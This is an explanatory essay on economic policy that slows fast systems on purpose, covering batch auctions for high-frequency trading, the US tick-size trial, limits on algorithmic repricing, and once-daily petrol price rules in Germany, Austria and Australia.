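In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that exchanges should stop processing orders one at a time. They found that competition between fast traders had raised the speed needed to take opportunities without making those opportunities smaller or rarer. That speed is expensive. In *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, Romero (2015) describes a privately built cable that cost $300 million.

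Their alternative is the frequent batch auction, which an exchange might hold every tenth of a second. It works like this:

1. During each interval, traders submit, change or cancel orders that nobody else can see.
2. When the interval ends, the exchange adds up how many shares traders want to buy and sell at each price.
3. It finds the price at which the two totals match, and all the trades in that batch take place at that price.
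4. It announces the result and carries unfilled orders over to the next auction.

Suppose a market maker is offering a contract at $101 when news raises its value to $105. In an ordinary market, the first of five fast traders to respond pays $101 and gains $4, and the other four get nothing. Being a microsecond faster than the rest is worth $4. In a batch auction, all five orders arrive in the same batch. A trader who bids $101 loses to one who bids $102, who loses to one who bids $103, and so on until the price is close to $105. The winner's gain and the market maker's loss are then both close to zero.

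The market maker also has more time to cancel. If it reacts 100 microseconds later than the fast traders, it is too late only when the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds before the auction, a thousandth of the interval.

Ordinary investors benefit because the market maker no longer has to charge them for losses to fast traders. In the earlier example, fast traders sniped two trades in ten, so the market maker had to offer prices of $98.70 and $101.30 to break even. Without sniping, it could cover the $3 cost of staying in the market by making the other eight trades at about $99.62 and $100.38. A buyer would save 92 cents and wait an average of a twentieth of a second.

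In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also predict from their theory that market makers would be willing to trade larger amounts, which should make small flash crashes less likely. But larger offers might not have absorbed a sale as big as the one in May 2010.

### What the race costs

Most market data record only successful orders, so they show who won a race but not who lost. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages that included failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the data contained 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

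Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 microseconds and accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, but together the races acted like a tax of 0.5 basis points on all trading, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. The researchers estimate that ending these races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%, and that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

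The worldwide figure is extrapolated from two months of data from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the London results. The 17% is a calculation of what investors would save if a new design ended the races completely. Nobody has yet measured that saving on a large exchange that switched to batches.

### Pauses after unusual events

An exchange can also trade continuously on ordinary days and pause only when prices move sharply. The pause gives slower buyers time to check whether anything has happened to the companies. In the Flash Crash, the price of the E-mini began to recover after a five-second pause, although one case isn't enough to establish that the pause caused the recovery.

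People may also change their behaviour because they expect a pause. Suppose an exchange will stop trading for an hour if a share falls from $100 to $90. When the price reaches $92, an owner who might need cash within the hour has a reason to sell at once, and her sale pushes the price closer to $90. A five-second pause would give her much less reason to hurry. Longer pauses give people more time to think, but they are also worse for anyone who needs to trade during them.

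### The US tick-size trial

From October 2016 to October 2018, US regulators ran a trial that made trading harder for algorithms without imposing any delay. The trial covered about 2,600 companies worth $3 billion or less. Regulators raised the tick, the smallest allowed step between quoted prices, from 1 cent to 5 cents for 1,200 randomly chosen shares and left it at 1 cent for the rest.

A larger tick makes it more expensive to get ahead of another trader's order. If an analyst bids $10.20 for a share, a fast trader can outbid her at $10.21 under the old one-cent tick, but must bid $10.25 under the new five-cent tick. Traders also need to update their offers less often, so fast traders find fewer outdated offers to take.

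Lee and Watts report in *Tick Size Tolls* that algorithmic trading fell by about 11% in the shares with the larger tick. The prices of these shares became better at predicting companies' earnings before they were announced. People also looked up more of these companies' official filings on the regulator's website. These lookups are more direct evidence of research than Weller had when he found less information in the prices of shares that algorithms traded heavily. Once the earnings were announced, prices absorbed the news no more slowly than before, so the extra research didn't seem to have an offsetting drawback in that respect.

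The slowdown made trading more expensive. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.24%, so someone who bought $10,000 of shares and then sold them paid about $24 more. Trading volume fell by about 18%.

Because the regulators chose the shares at random, the larger tick very probably caused these changes. But they randomised the tick rather than speed, so something other than the decline in algorithmic trading may have encouraged research. The larger tick also increased the number of shares on offer at the best prices, which could let an analyst buy more before her orders moved the price. She would then earn more from her research even if the algorithms were as fast as before.

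A larger tick can also make speed more valuable, because when traders can't outbid one another by a cent, more of them queue at the same price, and the first to arrive trades first. Lee and Watts cite a model by Yao and Ye in which this increases algorithmic trading, although it evidently wasn't the main effect in the trial.

Other studies of the trial disagree about whether it made prices more accurate. Lee and Watts suggest the answer depends on what researchers measure, because prices generally took longer to reflect existing information but investors had more reason to look for new information. To test whether speed was responsible, regulators would have to keep the tick size the same and randomly assign some shares to batch auctions.

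### Limits on repricing

For online shops, MacKay and Brown suggest either restricting how pricing software uses rivals' prices or making every firm change prices at the same intervals, such as once a day. Either proposal would stop a fast shop from responding to a slower rival's price cut before the rival has profited from it.

Both also have drawbacks. Software that can't look at a rival's prices may still infer a price cut from a sudden fall in its own sales. A shop that can reprice only once a week can't respond quickly when its costs or demand change. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, also by Brown and MacKay, warns that firms might charge more on average to cover this risk. Brown and MacKay think buyers could still be better off overall if competition improved enough.

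An online marketplace could impose such limits without a new law, since it can control how often its sellers change prices. Brown and MacKay point out that it may prefer not to. A marketplace that cares mainly about its sellers' profits gains from giving some sellers faster software than others, because this weakens competition without any agreement between the sellers. A marketplace that also sells its own products has a reason to keep the speed advantage for itself.

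### Petrol price rules

Several governments already limit how often petrol stations can raise their prices, mostly to make prices more predictable.

| Place | When prices can rise | When prices can fall |
|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, from 2001 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. |
| Austria, from 2011 | Once a day, at noon | At any time |
| Victoria, Australia, from March 2026 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | At any time |
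| Germany, from April 2026 | Once a day, at noon | At any time |

In Germany, the gap between petrol's retail and wholesale prices widened by 5 to 6 cents a litre after the rule began, with no clear change for diesel. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report this in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, using prices from about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the rule began. *Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy* similarly estimates that the rule added nearly 5 cents to the price of petrol and had no discernible effect on diesel.

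The rule began throughout Germany on the same day, so Jung and colleagues had no unaffected German stations for comparison. It also began a month after the start of the Iran war and just before Easter, both of which could also have affected margins. They adjusted for holidays and wholesale prices. Petrol margins had been fairly steady beforehand, but diesel margins had not, which makes the diesel result much less informative. Germany's economics ministry has to report on the rule after its first year, and it will also have no unaffected stations to compare.

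*Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) explains why such a rule might raise prices. A station that starts too high can cut its price later, but one that starts too low can't correct the mistake until the next day. Suppose a station's most profitable price is 5 cents above cost when demand is low and 8 cents above cost when demand is high. If demand is low at noon and has an even chance of being high later, the station does best to start at 6 cents above cost. It then cuts to 5 if demand stays low, but has to remain at 6 if demand rises.

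In this case the average price doesn't change, and drivers benefit because they avoid paying 8 cents at busy times. But if demand is likely to rise much further, the station starts at its high price even when noon is quiet, and drivers are worse off. Denter's model has only one station, so it leaves out competition.

Another reason to doubt these rules is that a German station can still match a rival's price cut within minutes, which discourages stations from cutting prices in the first place. Stations now change their prices about eight times a day instead of 22, according to Justus Haucap, one of the researchers on the Jung study (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Kritik an Spritpreisregel*, 2026). Fewer changes didn't make petrol cheaper. To restore the reward for undercutting, a government would have to delay the matching cuts, but drivers might object if it forbade a station to lower its price.

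The evidence from Austria is mixed. *Tackling High Fuel Prices* (Rengier and Preetz, 2026) notes that some studies found benefits, others found higher profit margins, and a recent one found no significant effect on prices. Austria also publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of its stations, which gives stations a reason to compete for a place on the list, while Germany publishes the prices of all its stations. The choice of hour seems less likely to be the problem, since *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (Siemroth, 2026) found, using a model of German stations, that the best time for an increase was close to noon.

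Victoria's rule combines a limit on increases with advance notice. According to the Premier of Victoria's *Daily Fuel Price Cap Now In Place To Stop Price Gouging*, stations must submit the next day's maximum price by 2 p.m., and the government publishes it at 4 p.m. A station takes little risk by submitting a high price, because if its rivals have submitted lower ones, it has until 6 a.m. to decide whether to cut its own.

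Western Australia's rule comes closest to Brown and MacKay's proposal for equal timing. Petrol stations submit the next day's prices without seeing their rivals' and can't change them for 24 hours, so a station that undercuts its rivals keeps the advantage for a whole day. Even so, Byrne and de Roos found in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019) that the large retailers in Perth gradually learned to coordinate their prices and raise their margins. Equal timing removes the advantage of reacting faster than rivals, but firms that compete every day can still reward one another for keeping prices high.

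### What delay costs

Slowing down a system also delays whatever good it does. If a thief is spending $200 a minute on a stolen card, blocking the card after ten minutes instead of one second costs the victim or the bank about $2,000. Longer delays may also attract more thieves. A bank can often avoid this problem by slowing down a different step. It could still block stolen cards at once, but hold large payments to new recipients for an hour so that customers who realise they have been tricked can cancel.

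Slowing a system down can do more harm than good when its speed prevents injuries, as in emergency braking. If automated cars reacted as slowly as human drivers, pedestrians would have less reason to step out in front of them, but each car would need more room to stop. Suppose fast braking prevents 100 injuries a year but makes pedestrians bolder, which leads to 20 more. Slower braking would prevent those 20 injuries but allow the other 100, so a city would do better to build safer crossings.

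A delay can also fail because rivals don't slow down. An exchange that starts trading in batches may lose business to one that doesn't, and it may lose income from selling fast connections. Slowing only one firm can create the speed gap that a regulator wants to close, as happened when Coles lost its fast price data and petrol margins in Melbourne rose. The same problem is more dangerous between nuclear rivals, so limits on readiness usually depend on both sides accepting them.

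### When a delay is likely to help

The legal scholar Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle make the general case for slower systems in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018). They argue that engineers sometimes make a system less efficient on purpose, to leave room for values such as fairness and trust. Their examples include IEX's coil of cable and Bitcoin, whose participants must solve laborious puzzles to add transactions to a shared record.

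Bitcoin also shows that making a system deliberately inefficient doesn't necessarily end a race. Whoever solves the puzzle first earns a reward, so participants have spent heavily on faster machines. A batch auction avoids this by making traders compete on price instead of speed. A regulator who wants to end a race should therefore check whether being slightly faster would still be profitable under the new rule.

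A delay is worth trying if people are responding to a system's speed rather than its accuracy or scale, and if the delay is long enough to change their best response. The tablet shops would need a delay of more than three days, while a tenth of a second may be enough for share traders. The delay must also apply to the action whose speed people are responding to. Germany slowed price increases, but undercutting is unprofitable because rivals quickly cut their prices in response.

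Slowing a system down helps only if the decision can wait, or if the designer can separate the urgent steps from the rest. The delay must also apply to competitors who could take advantage of it. People will adapt to the new rule, as German stations may have done by setting higher prices at the start of the day, so a regulator should ask how people could profit from the rule before introducing it.
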